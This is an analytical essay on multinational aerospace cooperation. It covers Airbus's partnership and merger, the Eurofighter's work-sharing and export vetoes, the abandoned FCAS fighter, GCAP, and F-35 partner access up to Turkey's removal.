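The partnership could easily have produced another Concorde. In 1967 the ministries had specified a cramped, "spartan" cabin that airlines did not want. After 1969 the design was guided by what customers wanted. A group of European airlines requested 860 changes, which led to more than 400 modifications, but the aircraft still first flew in October 1972, 33 days ahead of schedule. In 1971 Béteille added a longer-range version, which later made up more than three-quarters of the orders for the first model.

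Airlines dealt with a single sales organisation, which had full authority within agreed price targets. They also liked the partnership's legal form once Airbus explained it, because every partner backed the contract. When Airbus later considered changing that form, customers refused to transfer their contracts.

The technical centre was strong mainly because Aérospatiale's engineers in Toulouse did much of its coordinating work. They brought what they had learned about flight controls and cockpits on Concorde. Béteille, Kracht and Hawker Siddeley's Jim Thorne had worked together since the preliminary phase and stayed until the 1980s.

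Airbus also benefited from Boeing's lack of money. Boeing had spent more than 2 billion dollars on the 747 and had little left in the 1970s to answer the new competitor. American firms also proved to be a poor alternative to European partners. In July 1976 the French government approved studies for a 150-seat airliner with McDonnell Douglas and the French firm Dassault. McDonnell Douglas offered to pay 15 per cent of the development cost but wanted all the advanced work, all the sales, and a large French order for its existing aircraft. The talks collapsed in March 1977. One of the officials involved later told Ville that they had been ready to break up Airbus for the deal. France learned from the talks that its alternative to Airbus was to become a subcontractor, which made Airbus more attractive.

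The state loans continued, and the United States objected to them. Airbus points to a 1992 agreement in which the United States had accepted state loans of up to 33 per cent of a programme's development costs. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2004 and took its case to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Leeham News' *DS316 Q&A* (2010), a brief for the American side, quotes the WTO panel, which described the loans as unsecured and below market rates, with "back-loaded and success dependent repayment terms". According to Third World Network, the American government put the total at nearly 22 billion dollars. The WTO also ruled against American support for Boeing. Airbus would probably have failed without the loans, since no bank would have lent on the terms of 1969.

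### What the partnership cost

Airbus Industrie did not own the factories, so it could not make them do anything. Ville compares it to a child who has to give orders to its parents. In early 1977 the German partner cut production from two aircraft a month to one, which broke the partnership's statutes. It did not have the votes to do this, but the other partners could not assemble aircraft without German fuselages, and in February the supervisory board approved the cut after the fact. The market was just recovering. Airbus lost twelve aircraft from its schedule and needed two years to get back to two a month.

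The fixed prices hid the partners' costs from Airbus Industrie and from one another, so Airbus Industrie could not tell whether a given sale made money. The partners also ran their own purchasing and kept their own accounts. Airbus still grew, and in 1999 it took more orders than Boeing, 476 against 355. But it was planning the A380, a double-deck airliner that would cost more than 10 billion dollars to develop, and the partnership had no shares to sell and no capital to borrow against. Boeing had also bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and in December of that year the French, German and British governments called on their firms to merge.

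In July 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged into the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company (EADS). Their shares of 37.9, 37.9 and 4.2 per cent gave EADS 80 per cent of Airbus, and the British firm, now called BAE Systems, kept its 20 per cent. In 2001 the partners transferred their Airbus factories and staff to a single company, which could at last see what its aircraft cost to build. BAE sold its share to EADS in 2006 for 2.75 billion euros. This again left Britain without an ownership share, though its factories still made the wings.

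### One company with two of everything

EADS had a French and a German chairman, a French and a German chief executive, and head offices in Paris and Munich. The German carmaker Daimler held about 30 per cent of the shares, as did a French holding company that combined the stakes of the French state and the Lagardère group.

Wiring problems on the A380 showed how incomplete the merger was. Each aircraft contained about 530 kilometres of wiring. Engineers in Hamburg designed the wiring for their sections with an older version of the design software that Toulouse used, and the two versions handled design changes differently. When the sections reached Toulouse, many of the cables were too short, and workers had to redo the wiring by hand on the first aircraft. Each firm had chosen its own tools during the partnership, and five years after the merger nobody had made them adopt common ones.

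In June 2006 EADS announced a further delay to the A380, and its shares fell by 26 per cent in a day. By October the aircraft was about two years late, and the company expected to lose 4.8 billion euros in profits by 2010. The French co-chief executive of EADS and the German head of Airbus had both resigned in July. The new head of Airbus left after three months, in a dispute over how much authority he would have.

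The rescue plan of February 2007 cut 10,000 jobs: 4,300 in France, 3,700 in Germany, 1,600 in Britain and 400 in Spain. A few days earlier, Angela Merkel and Jacques Chirac met and called for a fair division of the burden. Soon after, a German minister told the European Parliament that restructuring was "the business of the company", according to B2's *Airbus or highlighting the absence of any oversight of European industrial policy* (2007). In July the French and German governments agreed to have one chairman, who was German, and one chief executive, who was French. The new head of Airbus was German.

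In September 2012 EADS and BAE announced that they were discussing a merger that would give EADS's shareholders 60 per cent of the combined company and BAE's 40 per cent. The firms agreed on the business case, but the governments could not agree on their own stakes. Britain wanted to limit French and German influence over a company that supplied its armed forces, while Germany wanted a stake as large as France's. The talks ended on 10 October, mainly because of German opposition.

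The failure led the governments to give up some of their control. In March 2013 the shareholders abolished the pact between the French and German blocs. The governments lost their power to nominate directors and to veto the company's strategy, and most of the board became independent. France and Germany kept special rights over sensitive military work, and no single shareholder may now own more than 15 per cent. Germany, which had relied on Daimler to represent it, bought enough shares to match France's stake.

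France and Germany still hold equal stakes in Airbus, at 10.8 per cent each in June 2026, while Spain holds just over 4 per cent (Devillers 2026, *Airbus*). Devillers argues that the three states still make the company politically untouchable. That may be true of how governments treat Airbus from outside, but the three states have less power inside the company than they once had. Airbus' *Powers*, which lists the matters reserved for the board, requires only a simple majority for most of them, including a change in the nature of the business.

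### Whether the partnership or the company succeeded

Ville credits the partnership with Airbus's success. He says it never put the consortium at a disadvantage against Boeing, because it kept head-office managers away from the people running the factories. He wrote many of the partnership's rules, so he is not neutral, but the dates support his view. The partnership launched every Airbus airliner up to the A340, including the A320, which became the company's best seller. Airbus had caught up with Boeing before the merger, so the merger cannot be the cause.

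The case for the single company rests on what Airbus did after the merger. A partnership without capital would have struggled to pay for the A380, and one whose members hid their costs could not have closed duplicate sites or moved work to the cheapest factory. The A380 crisis happened because two sets of engineers were still working as if they belonged to separate firms, so it is not good evidence against the merger. Boeing's 787 was more than three years late even though Boeing had been a single company for decades. In 2019 Airbus delivered 863 aircraft, more than twice as many as Boeing, but Boeing's most popular model was grounded that year after two fatal crashes, so the comparison proves little about the effect of either company's structure.

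The partnership was probably the only form that France, Germany and Britain would have accepted in the 1970s, because it let each keep its own firm, accounts and factories. It became a burden as each new aircraft cost more. By 2013 the governments could give up their rights because Airbus had customers and could raise money from private investors. In 1969 it had no customers, and only the governments were willing to lend it 2,050 million francs, repayable only if the aircraft sold.

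## The Eurofighter and the abandoned Franco-German fighter

Airbus could let the airlines settle many arguments about design, because an airliner they did not want would not sell. A fighter's first customers are the governments that pay for its development, and each can insist on the aircraft its own air force wants. European governments have twice tried to build a fighter as near-equals. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain built the Eurofighter, but it arrived years late. France and Germany, with Spain, spent nine years on a successor and dropped it in June 2026 without building a prototype.

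### France leaves in 1985

In December 1983 the air force chiefs of Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain issued an outline requirement for a common fighter. France wanted a light aircraft, partly because it had to fly from small aircraft carriers and partly because light fighters sold well abroad. Britain and West Germany wanted a heavier one that could intercept Soviet aircraft at long range. Dassault, the French maker of the Mirage fighters, also asked for design authority and the largest share of the work.

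The dispute lasted about a year and a half. Dassault was already building its own experimental aircraft, so France could hold out. On 2 August 1985, at a meeting in Turin, Britain, West Germany and Italy agreed to go ahead without France. Spain hesitated but joined them in September despite French pressure. The experimental aircraft became the Rafale, which France has built alone ever since.

### One customer and one supplier for four countries

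The four governments buy the Eurofighter through a single agency near Munich, now called the NATO Eurofighter and Tornado Management Agency (NETMA). It also looks after the Tornado, an older aircraft that Britain, Germany and Italy built together. A board of government representatives directs NETMA and must decide unanimously.

NETMA signs its main contracts with Eurofighter GmbH for the aircraft and Eurojet for the engines. The manufacturers that own both companies are also their main suppliers, so Eurofighter GmbH, like Airbus Industrie, has to manage its owners. British Aerospace and the German partner each took 33 per cent of Eurofighter GmbH, the Italian firm Aeritalia took 21 per cent and Spain's CASA took 13 per cent. When the German and Spanish firms merged into EADS in 2000, a single company came to hold 46 per cent.

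Each country's firms were to build a share of every aircraft equal to that country's share of the total purchase. British Aerospace builds the front fuselage, the German firm the centre fuselage, and the Italian firm most of the rear. Italy makes the left wing and Spain the right. Each country also has its own assembly line for the aircraft it buys.

| | Planned in the 1980s | Share (%) | Production contract of 1998 | Share (%) | Ordered under that contract | Share (%) |
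|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 250 | 33 | 232 | 37.4 | 160 | 33.9 |
| Germany | 250 | 33 | 180 | 29.0 | 143 | 30.3 |
| Italy | 165 | 21 | 121 | 19.5 | 96 | 20.3 |
| Spain | 100 | 13 | 87 | 14.0 | 73 | 15.5 |
| Total | 765 | 100 | 620 | 100 | 472 | 100 |

The rule became awkward once the Cold War ended and governments wanted fewer aircraft. Germany cut its planned purchase from 250 to 140 but wanted to keep about a third of the work. Under the rule, 140 aircraft out of 580 would have entitled its firms to 24 per cent. After long negotiations with Britain, Germany agreed in January 1996 to buy 40 more aircraft to keep its factories busy, raising its share to 29 per cent.

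The four countries did not adjust the work shares again when they later cut their orders to 472 aircraft. By then the factories were tooled and each part had been assigned to a manufacturer, so moving a section to another country would have cost more than correcting the imbalance was worth. The British government still puts its industry's share of each aircraft at 37 per cent, although Britain bought 34 per cent of the aircraft.

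### Disputes among four equals

No partner could overrule the others, so they had to settle serious disputes by offering concessions or assurances. In the late 1980s, for example, Britain, Italy and Spain supported a new radar design led by the British firm Ferranti, while West Germany preferred a development of an American radar already in service. Ferranti was in financial trouble, which gave the Germans a good reason to doubt it. West Germany gave way in 1990, after the British government assured it that a larger British company, GEC, would be allowed to take over Ferranti's radar business.

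Germany came closest to leaving in 1992. Its defence minister, Volker Rühe, announced that Germany would not go on to production, because the country faced no Soviet threat and had to pay for reunification. The manufacturers studied seven versions meant to be cheaper and concluded that most would cost more than the existing design, since much of the development money was already spent. By the end of the year the four governments had relaunched the same aircraft as the Eurofighter 2000, with less equipment for countries that wanted to save money.

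### What the auditors found

The Royal Air Force received its first Eurofighters, which it calls Typhoons, in June 2003, 54 months late. In *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011), Britain's National Audit Office put the forecast cost of development and production at £20.2 billion, £3.5 billion more than the government had originally approved, for 72 fewer aircraft. Including development, the forecast average cost per aircraft had risen 75 per cent, from about £72 million under the original plan to £126 million. The auditors criticised slow decision-making among the four nations and found that shortages of spare parts were keeping aircraft on the ground.

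In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Auditors estimated that the country's Eurofighters would cost about 60 billion euros over their service lives, twice what the defence ministry had planned.

Part of the rise in cost per aircraft came from smaller orders, which would have raised it with or without a consortium, because development costs the same however many aircraft a government buys. The Rafale, with a single government and a single lead contractor, also entered service years late and in smaller numbers than France had planned. But Britain could not cut its order as freely as France could. The 1998 contract committed each government to buying a set number of aircraft, partly because Britain had worried that Germany would back out. A decade later Britain itself wanted fewer aircraft, but in 2009 it agreed to order 40 more to meet its obligations. It counted 24 of them as replacements for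 aircraft it had passed on to Saudi Arabia.

### How one partner can stop an export

Every Eurofighter contains a German centre fuselage, wherever the aircraft is assembled, and a German firm needs a licence from Berlin to send military parts abroad. Britain can negotiate a sale and assemble the aircraft in Lancashire, but it cannot complete them without that licence. Each of the four governments has the same power over the others' exports, regardless of votes or how much of the programme it has paid for, so Spain could stop a sale as effectively as Germany.

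Saudi Arabia bought 72 Typhoons through Britain in 2007, and in March 2018 it signed a statement of intent to buy 48 more. That October Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul. Germany stopped approving arms exports to the kingdom, which was also fighting a war in Yemen. Jeremy Hunt, then the British foreign secretary, asked his German counterpart to exempt joint projects. Berlin later relaxed the rules for some joint programmes but would not allow the export of the new Typhoons. In July 2023 Chancellor Olaf Scholz said he did not expect a decision to deliver them any time soon. By that autumn French newspapers were reporting that the Saudis had asked Dassault for a price on 54 Rafales.

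In January 2024 Germany's foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, said her government would no longer block Britain's sale of the aircraft to Saudi Arabia, noting that the Saudis had shot down missiles fired at Israel by the Houthi movement in Yemen. The block had lasted more than five years. At the end of 2025 the Saudis had still not signed for the 48 aircraft. The delay may have lost the partners the order, though the Saudis had other reasons to wait, including the chance of buying American F-35s.

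Turkey's case was shorter. It announced in November 2023 that it wanted 40 Eurofighters, and Britain and Spain supported the sale. Germany delayed it, and in April 2025 the outgoing Scholz government reportedly refused again after Turkish authorities arrested Istanbul's mayor, the main rival to President Erdoğan. Friedrich Merz's new government approved the sale in July 2025. In October Turkey ordered 20 aircraft through Britain for £8 billion, with the first due in 2030.

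Both blocks ended when Germany changed its mind. Neither Britain nor the other partners found a way round them. Germany's refusals also hurt German firms, which would have built more than a quarter of each aircraft. A German government that objects to a customer on principle may think that loss justified, but its partners lose out too, without having made the choice.

### Nine years of FCAS

President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel announced the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in July 2017. They wanted a new fighter to replace the Rafale and the Eurofighter from about 2040, with drones flying alongside it and a secure network, the "combat cloud", connecting them. Spain joined in 2019.

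After the Saudi affair, France wanted protection against a German veto. In October 2019 the two governments agreed not to oppose each other's exports of jointly developed weapons unless a sale harmed the objecting government's direct interests or national security. They would also license parts for each other's national weapons almost automatically if the parts made up less than 20 per cent of the weapon's value. The exception left much room for argument, but France had addressed the problem before the project had any aircraft to sell.

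The three governments split the development work into parts and gave each a lead firm:

| Part | Lead |
|---|---|
| Fighter | Dassault, with Airbus as main partner |
| Engine | Safran of France and MTU of Germany, through a joint company |
| Drones | Airbus |
| Combat cloud | Airbus |
| Sensors | Indra of Spain |
| Stealth | Airbus in Spain |
| Simulation | Shared among the partners |

Dassault and Airbus began the project with a joint concept study worth 65 million euros in January 2019, followed by a first research contract worth 150 million in February 2020. The next stage, worth 3.2 billion, was supposed to start in 2021 but did not begin until December 2022. It was meant to prepare a demonstrator aircraft to fly before the end of the decade. The governments would then have to agree on another contract to build it.

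Each stage of the Franco-German fighter needed fresh signatures, and in Germany the parliament's budget committee had to approve the money. These pauses protected taxpayers but also gave every partner a regular opportunity to reopen the terms. The Eurofighter's 1998 contract, by contrast, had settled most of the terms for the whole production run.

### Who leads the aircraft

At first France and Germany were to share the work equally, so Dassault expected half of the fighter. When Spain joined, each country was entitled to a third. Airbus represented both Germany and Spain, which left it with two-thirds of the work on an aircraft that Dassault was supposed to lead.

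Éric Trappier, Dassault's chief executive, complained to French parliamentarians that his firm was responsible for the fighter but lacked the authority to match. He said Dassault could not choose its suppliers freely, because their nationalities had to fit the agreed national shares, and that on many decisions it had to persuade two Airbus teams that could outvote it. Airbus answered that Dassault had accepted these rules, and that the lead firm in a joint programme should not treat its partners as subcontractors.

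The quarrel was partly about sharing technical knowledge. Dassault agreed to share what the firms developed together with public money, but refused to hand over what it already knew about flight controls and other parts of fighter design. It had built up that knowledge over decades, and this was the main thing that set it apart from its competitors. Germany worried that it would pay for an aircraft it could not modify or maintain without the French. The contract of December 2022 came only after long negotiations over this point, and the firms were soon arguing again about how to divide the work.

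In July 2025 German media reported that France wanted about 80 per cent of the work on the fighter. Dassault said the issue was leadership, not a percentage. In September Trappier told journalists that the Germans should build a fighter alone if they wanted to. Guillaume Faury, the head of Airbus, said in turn that Dassault could leave if it did not like what the partners had agreed.

### Two different aircraft

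France needs its next fighter to carry a nuclear missile and to land on an aircraft carrier. Carrier operations limit the aircraft's weight and size, and its undercarriage has to survive much harder landings. Germany has no carrier. Its air force would deliver American nuclear bombs under a NATO arrangement, and Germany had already ordered F-35s for that task.

Both governments had known about these differences from the beginning. In April 2018 their defence ministers signed a common statement of requirements, assuming that one design could satisfy both. The doubts became public late, and by early 2026 Merz was asking whether Germany needed a new crewed fighter at all. He said it did not need one that could carry nuclear weapons and land on a ship. Faury suggested the partners could build two fighters within the same programme, which would have ended the argument over leadership but lost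 most of the savings from sharing.

Merz and Macron finally discussed the project at a summit in Montenegro in early June 2026 and concluded that the deadlock would not break. German officials announced the decision on 8 June. According to Rinke, the two sides were moving towards keeping the FCAS name for the combat cloud and the other systems around the aircraft, so that Macron would not have to declare the whole project dead. Tech Times' *Germany Kills €100 Billion FCAS Fighter at ILA Berlin* (2026) reports that 4 billion of the expected 100 billion euros had been spent by then. Stopping in 2026 was therefore much cheaper than it would have been after a production contract.

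The participants disagree about who was to blame for the project's failure. In March, when the talks were already close to failing, Trappier blamed Airbus for refusing to work under Dassault's leadership. On 1 July he told a Senate committee that he regretted the end of the project (Public Sénat, *Avion de combat du futur*, 2026). Airbus said Dassault had tried to rewrite a division of roles it had already signed. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, mainly blamed Dassault's position on intellectual property and the different military requirements. He added that the two governments had been unable to make the companies cooperate and that "we wouldn't set up a program in this way again" (Sprenger, *After FCAS demise, Germany's options include ordering more F-35 warplanes*, 2026).

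Pistorius's remark about the companies is probably the most revealing. The Dassault family controls Dassault Aviation, which had enough Rafale orders to do without FCAS for years. Macron could ask Trappier to compromise, but he had little to threaten him with, since France needed Dassault for its current fighters and their successors.

### What the three countries have done since

France has started on a fighter of its own. Two days after the announcement, the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, told the Senate that French industry could build it by 2040 and could use the work already paid for under FCAS, according to Boursorama's *Quel successeur au Rafale sans le Scaf?* (2026). The ministry plans to begin a prototype phase in 2027 and start developing the production aircraft in 2029, according to Lausson's *Successeur du Rafale* (2026). It has not yet chosen between working alone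 and finding new partners, possibly Sweden or India.

Meanwhile France is paying for an improved Rafale, the F5, which will fly with drones. Boero's *Ça s'accélère grandement pour le futur Rafale F5 français* (2026) reports that the defence procurement agency placed the first contracts in September with Dassault, the engine maker Safran, the electronics firm Thales and the missile maker MBDA. In August Trappier said that what the French press calls the "Super Rafale" would be ready between 2033 and 2035. Boursorama's *Super Rafale* (2026) also reports his position that Dassault can cooperate with other countries but does not develop aircraft jointly with them.

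Germany has taken longer to choose. In June Airbus and seven other German firms formed a group called Team Gen Six to press for a fighter with a large German role. Six Spanish firms, including Indra, joined them, according to *德国六代机合作艰难求破局* (郭, 2026), a Chinese defence newspaper's survey of Germany's options. The same month, the German cabinet adopted an aviation strategy that called for German industry to lead military aircraft projects or have a substantial say in them. Pistorius later ruled out a purely German fighter, saying that German industry could not manage one alone and that he expected a decision by the end of March 2027 (dpa-AFX, *Pistorius*, 2026).

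He said that either Germany could join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), the fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan are developing, or Airbus could lead a new European project that would produce an aircraft in the early 2040s. Spain would be part of the Airbus project, and Sweden's Saab might join too.

In October Politico published the contents of an internal ministry paper recommending Sweden and Spain as partners. *Schweden oder Briten* (Linnemann, 2026) reports that the officials found the three countries' military requirements very similar and proposed a joint company between Airbus and Saab, with Saab's Gripen E fighter filling the gap until the new one was ready. Linnemann also warns that someone may have leaked the paper to improve Germany's bargaining position with the GCAP countries. Sweden has made no commitment. In September its procurement agency gave Saab a contract for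 studies and technology tests up to 2028, which leaves the choice of aircraft open.

Spain needs a partner more than Germany does, because it has old American F-18s to replace but too few to justify the cost of a new design. It had been an equal member of FCAS, with a third of the work, but France and Germany ended the fighter project between themselves. Airbus had represented Spain in the main industrial dispute, so Spain had little chance to mediate the way Japan and Australia did in the Intelsat talks.

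### A third design

Britain, Italy and Japan announced GCAP in December 2022 and signed a treaty for it a year later. They want an aircraft in service by 2035. As with the Eurofighter, a joint government agency acts as the customer. Its headquarters are in Britain, and its first chief executive was Japanese.

On the industrial side, BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and a Japanese company backed by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries each own a third of a joint company, Edgewing, whose first head is an Italian. The owners gave Edgewing design authority for the aircraft's whole service life, which they expect to last beyond 2070. Leonardo and BAE still build parts in their own factories, but Edgewing has the formal right to settle design disputes. No company had an equivalent right over the whole Eurofighter, and Dassault had only part of it on FCAS.

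The three countries also have compatible needs. Japan wants a long-range aircraft to replace its F-2 fighters, and Britain and Italy want to replace their Eurofighters. None of them has asked for a version that lands on a carrier. In March 2024 Japan's cabinet relaxed its strict rules on arms exports to allow sales of the fighter to other countries, which the British and Italians considered essential to keep the price down.

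Equal shares in GCAP have not removed suspicion between the partners. In April 2025 the Italian defence minister, Guido Crosetto, complained that Britain was not sharing enough of its technology. But the programme has continued, and Italy's parliament approved almost 9 billion euros for it in 2026.

Each of the three members can veto Germany's entry. Britain is the most eager to admit it. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Merz a route into the project in October, and the two governments agreed to explore it, according to Großwald's *Burnham Offers Germany a Route Into GCAP With Italy and Japan* (2026). Germany would bring money and orders. But with four equal partners instead of three, each existing member's share would fall from 33.3 to 25 per cent, so its firms would lose a quarter of their work on each aircraft. The total number of aircraft would have to rise by a third to make up the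 loss. Japan also needs the fighter by 2035, and renegotiating the division of work could delay it.

In November the *Financial Times* reported that Crosetto wanted to admit Germany only as an observer, a status Canada already has. Observers take no part in design or development. The Italian government denied the report and said it supported full membership after an initial period as an observer. Linnemann doubts the denial in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (2026), because both Italy and Japan had reacted coolly to Burnham's offer. Ulrich Schlie, a political scientist at the University of Bonn, thinks GCAP would be strategically the best choice for Germany but has come too late, because the partners have already made important decisions (Prior, *$87 Billion Defense Prize Hangs Over Germany's Next-Generation Fighter Jet Decision*, 2026).

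### Which explanation fits

People who followed FCAS usually say it failed because nobody had final authority, because the two countries wanted different aircraft, or because the main partners had good alternatives. The cases in the table help separate these explanations.

| Project | Who could settle a design dispute | Military requirements | Main alternative for the partner most likely to leave | Outcome |
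|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-nation fighter, 1983–85 | Nobody | France's differed | France could build the Rafale | France left |
| Eurofighter | Nobody without the others' consent | Broadly similar | Germany found no cheaper design in 1992 | Delivered 54 months late to Britain |
| FCAS fighter | Dassault, with limits | France's differed | France could build a new fighter alone | Abandoned in 2026 |
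| GCAP | Edgewing | Broadly similar | Not yet tested | Due in 2035 |

The lack of a final decider cannot fully explain why the FCAS fighter was abandoned, because the Eurofighter had even less of one. Four governments had to agree on everything important, and the firms owned the company that was supposed to direct them. The arrangement was slow and expensive, but it produced an aircraft that has been in service for more than twenty years. A project without a final decider can also fail technically, as the Europa rocket did, but the FCAS fighter never got far enough for that.

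Different requirements are a better explanation, since they were present in both projects that broke up and largely absent from the two that did not. Pistorius names them as a main cause, and a heavy interceptor and a carrier aircraft do need different designs. But governments can pay to reduce such a conflict by building different versions, as the Americans did with the F-35. France and Germany also signed a common requirement in 2018 and continued for eight years despite their differences. The disagreement mattered most once each had begun to think it could get an aircraft closer to its needs elsewhere.

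The alternatives open to each country explain this timing best. France could build a fighter alone in both 1985 and 2026, and by 2026 Dassault also had a full order book. Germany had no obvious alternative to France in 2017, but by 2026 it had F-35s on order and GCAP was well under way. In 1992, by contrast, Rühe wanted to leave the Eurofighter but found no cheaper alternative. Germany could also leave FCAS before the expensive contracts, whereas by 1992 it had already spent or committed most of its share of the Eurofighter's development costs.

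A project can survive even when one partner has a good alternative. France could probably have developed Ariane alone, but it worked with partners because it led the programme, and in return it paid most of the cost. On the FCAS fighter, Dassault wanted something close to that authority while France was paying a third of the cost. Germany and Spain were unwilling to pay two-thirds for an aircraft that a French firm would control.

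The most plausible account combines two of the explanations. Partners can keep equal shares without anyone having the final say when they all need the project, as the Eurofighter countries did. This is much harder when one partner could do the job alone, because that partner will expect to lead and will leave if the others refuse. The different requirements also made leaving more attractive to France and made its departure easier for Germany to accept.

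The evidence for this is thin. Both projects that broke up included France, and Dassault was the difficult partner in both, so the company's habits might explain as much as its bargaining position. Trappier's August remark that Dassault does not develop aircraft jointly with foreign countries supports that reading. GCAP could be a better test if one of its members acquired a strong alternative of its own. Britain, Italy and Japan all currently need the aircraft, and none has shown that it could pay for it alone.

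## The F-35 and Galileo, where access was ranked and withdrawn

Each of the Eurofighter's four governments could stop the others' exports, because its firms made parts that every aircraft needed. The United States set up its own joint fighter so that no foreign partner would have that power. Eight allies paid into the Joint Strike Fighter, now called the F-35, at one of three levels, with higher levels bringing more influence and information. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has open signals that anyone can receive and encrypted ones that only approved governments can use. Both programmes later withdrew access from a country that had helped pay for them. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019, and Britain lost access to the secure part of Galileo by leaving the EU.

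### What a partner's money bought

GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a review by the US Congress's audit office, sets out the terms on which the allies joined the development phase. The table's last two columns show how unevenly the allies paid and how many staff each could place in the American office that ran the programme.

| Country | Level | Paid towards development (million dollars) | Aircraft it expected to buy | Paid per expected aircraft (million dollars) | Staff in the programme office |
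|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | 28,565 | 2,443 | 11.7 | – |
| Britain | I | 2,056 | 150 | 13.7 | 10 |
| Italy | II | 1,028 | 131 | 7.8 | 5 |
| Netherlands | II | 800 | 85 | 9.4 | 3 |
| Turkey | III | 175 | 100 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Australia | III | 144 | 100 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Norway | III | 122 | 48 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Denmark | III | 110 | 48 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Canada | III | 100 | 60 | 1.7 | 1 |

Britain paid more per aircraft than the United States did. In return, it helped set the requirements, which included British military needs, and took part in choosing Lockheed Martin as the manufacturer in 2001. Its senior representative reported directly to the programme manager. A Level III country had one person in the programme office and no direct vote on requirements.

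The right to use technical data also depended on a country's level. Britain could use the data for any version of the aircraft, Italy for two of the three versions, and the Netherlands for one version and its existing F-16s. The other five could use it only for work on the programme. But staff from countries at every level could read most of the programme's unclassified documents, so Denmark got much the same early information about the aircraft's cost and progress as Britain, for about a twentieth of what Britain paid.

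The Americans had wanted 2.5 billion dollars from Britain, and when Britain offered 2.06 billion, they accepted it and lowered the targets for the other partners. Partners also did not have to share cost overruns, even as the development estimate rose from 21.2 billion dollars in 1996 to 33.1 billion in 2003. France had accepted a similar burden to get Ariane built and, like the United States, kept design authority. The Pentagon expected its return in export sales, foreign suppliers, and allies that flew the same aircraft.

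Countries could also join below the lowest level of partnership. Israel and Singapore each agreed to pay about 50 million dollars for studies of whether the aircraft would suit them. This arrangement included regular briefings but no representatives in the program office.

### Competing for the work

Lockheed Martin and its main suppliers were to choose F-35 subcontractors by competition, wherever they were based, with no geographical return. The Pentagon blamed guaranteed work shares for delays and extra cost on earlier joint weapons. Canada joined largely because its officials understood that Canadian firms would otherwise have no chance to bid. By 2006 those firms had bid for 340 contracts and won 144, worth 490 million dollars over ten years, more than three times what their government had put in.

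But work shares returned. Some governments could not have won support for the programme at home without a promise of contracts, so Lockheed Martin signed agreements with them on the work their firms could compete for and its likely value. GAO found that at least one foreign company had been promised specific work. Pentagon officials conceded that these agreements departed from competition and hoped they would stay rare. Most partners could also leave the development phase if their firms won too little work.

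American export law also affected the competition, because foreign firms needed permission to see the technical data for their bids. The first phase of the programme required more than 400 such authorisations, and officials expected the second to require over 1,000. One partner complained that its companies had missed bids because the licences came too late.

The contracts gave governments a reason to stay even when they doubted the aircraft. A Canadian official told members of parliament that if Canada withdrew, its firms would finish their existing contracts but get no new ones (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca).

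In 2006 the nine governments signed a second agreement, for production and upkeep, which dropped the levels and divided common costs according to planned orders. Turkey, now formally an equal member, still planned to buy 100 aircraft and agreed to pay up to $690 million, as much as Australia and more than the Netherlands.

### What stayed under American control

American auditors estimated in 2011 that software provided about 80 per cent of the F-35's functions. Whoever holds the source code decides what the aircraft can do and which weapons it can carry. An owner without the code can fly the aircraft but has to ask the code's holder for changes.

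The aircraft also needs up-to-date data. Before a mission, crews load files describing enemy radars and missiles, which the aircraft uses to recognise threats and plot the route that best avoids detection. *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, an article on the military aviation site TWZ, describes how an American unit programs and tests these files for the partners, at their expense. American policy does not let those countries run their own tests outside the United States.

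The files travel through a computer network called ALIS, which the Pentagon is replacing with ODIN. ALIS also orders spare parts and schedules maintenance. Many electronic components come as sealed boxes that the owner may not open and must send to an approved workshop for repair. Lockheed Martin and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney kept many of the rights to the technical data, so they largely decide which repairs others may do.

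Britain fought hardest against these limits. Its ministers wanted "operational sovereignty", the ability to use and maintain British aircraft without asking Washington. In March 2006 the procurement minister, Lord Drayson, and Australian officials told Congress that their countries would not sign the production agreement unless they were guaranteed the technology this required, according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*. Britain and the United States reached an outline agreement in August. That December a committee of British MPs still thought the assurances too vague and urged the ministry to start work on another aircraft if it did not get firm ones by the end of the year.

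Drayson signed on 12 December, saying he had received the assurances in the previous 24 hours. According to The Independent, he told reporters that Britain would have an unbroken chain of command over its aircraft and would not, for example, need American personnel on its carriers.

In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that the United States would not give the source code to any partner. An American facility would change the software and send the updates to every operator. The British defence ministry replied that it had the data it needed at that stage and was confident of getting the rest. *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2010), from a British defence college, says that the Americans had reopened a dispute that the president and prime minister had settled in 2006. That may be too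 harsh, since Drayson publicly described the freedom to operate the aircraft, which a country can have without the code.

Britain's bargaining position weakened between 2006, when the Americans wanted its signature, and 2009, when they already had it and Britain was building two aircraft carriers around the F-35. *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) adds that Britain was waiting for the Senate to approve a treaty easing American arms export rules for British firms, and did not want to jeopardize the approval.

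Israel gained more independence than any of the partners, although it had paid far less. According to TWZ, it is the only operator that has negotiated the right to fly its F-35s outside the ALIS and ODIN network, install its own software, and do the heaviest maintenance at home without American involvement. It did not get the source code either, and still buys parts from abroad. Its electronics industry, which could write the software, and its strong support in Congress probably counted for more than the 50 million dollars it paid. The partnership levels determined what a government could see and say during development, but not how independent it would be once the aircraft arrived.

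### How Turkey was removed

Turkey's firms made parts for the F-35's fuselage, landing gear and engine, and its air force planned to buy 100 aircraft. In December 2017 Turkey agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system designed to find and shoot down aircraft like the F-35. The Pentagon feared that if Turkey operated both, the S-400's radar would record what an F-35 looks like from many angles and the data would reach Russia. Turkey said it could manage the risk and proposed a working group with NATO, but the United States turned the proposal down.

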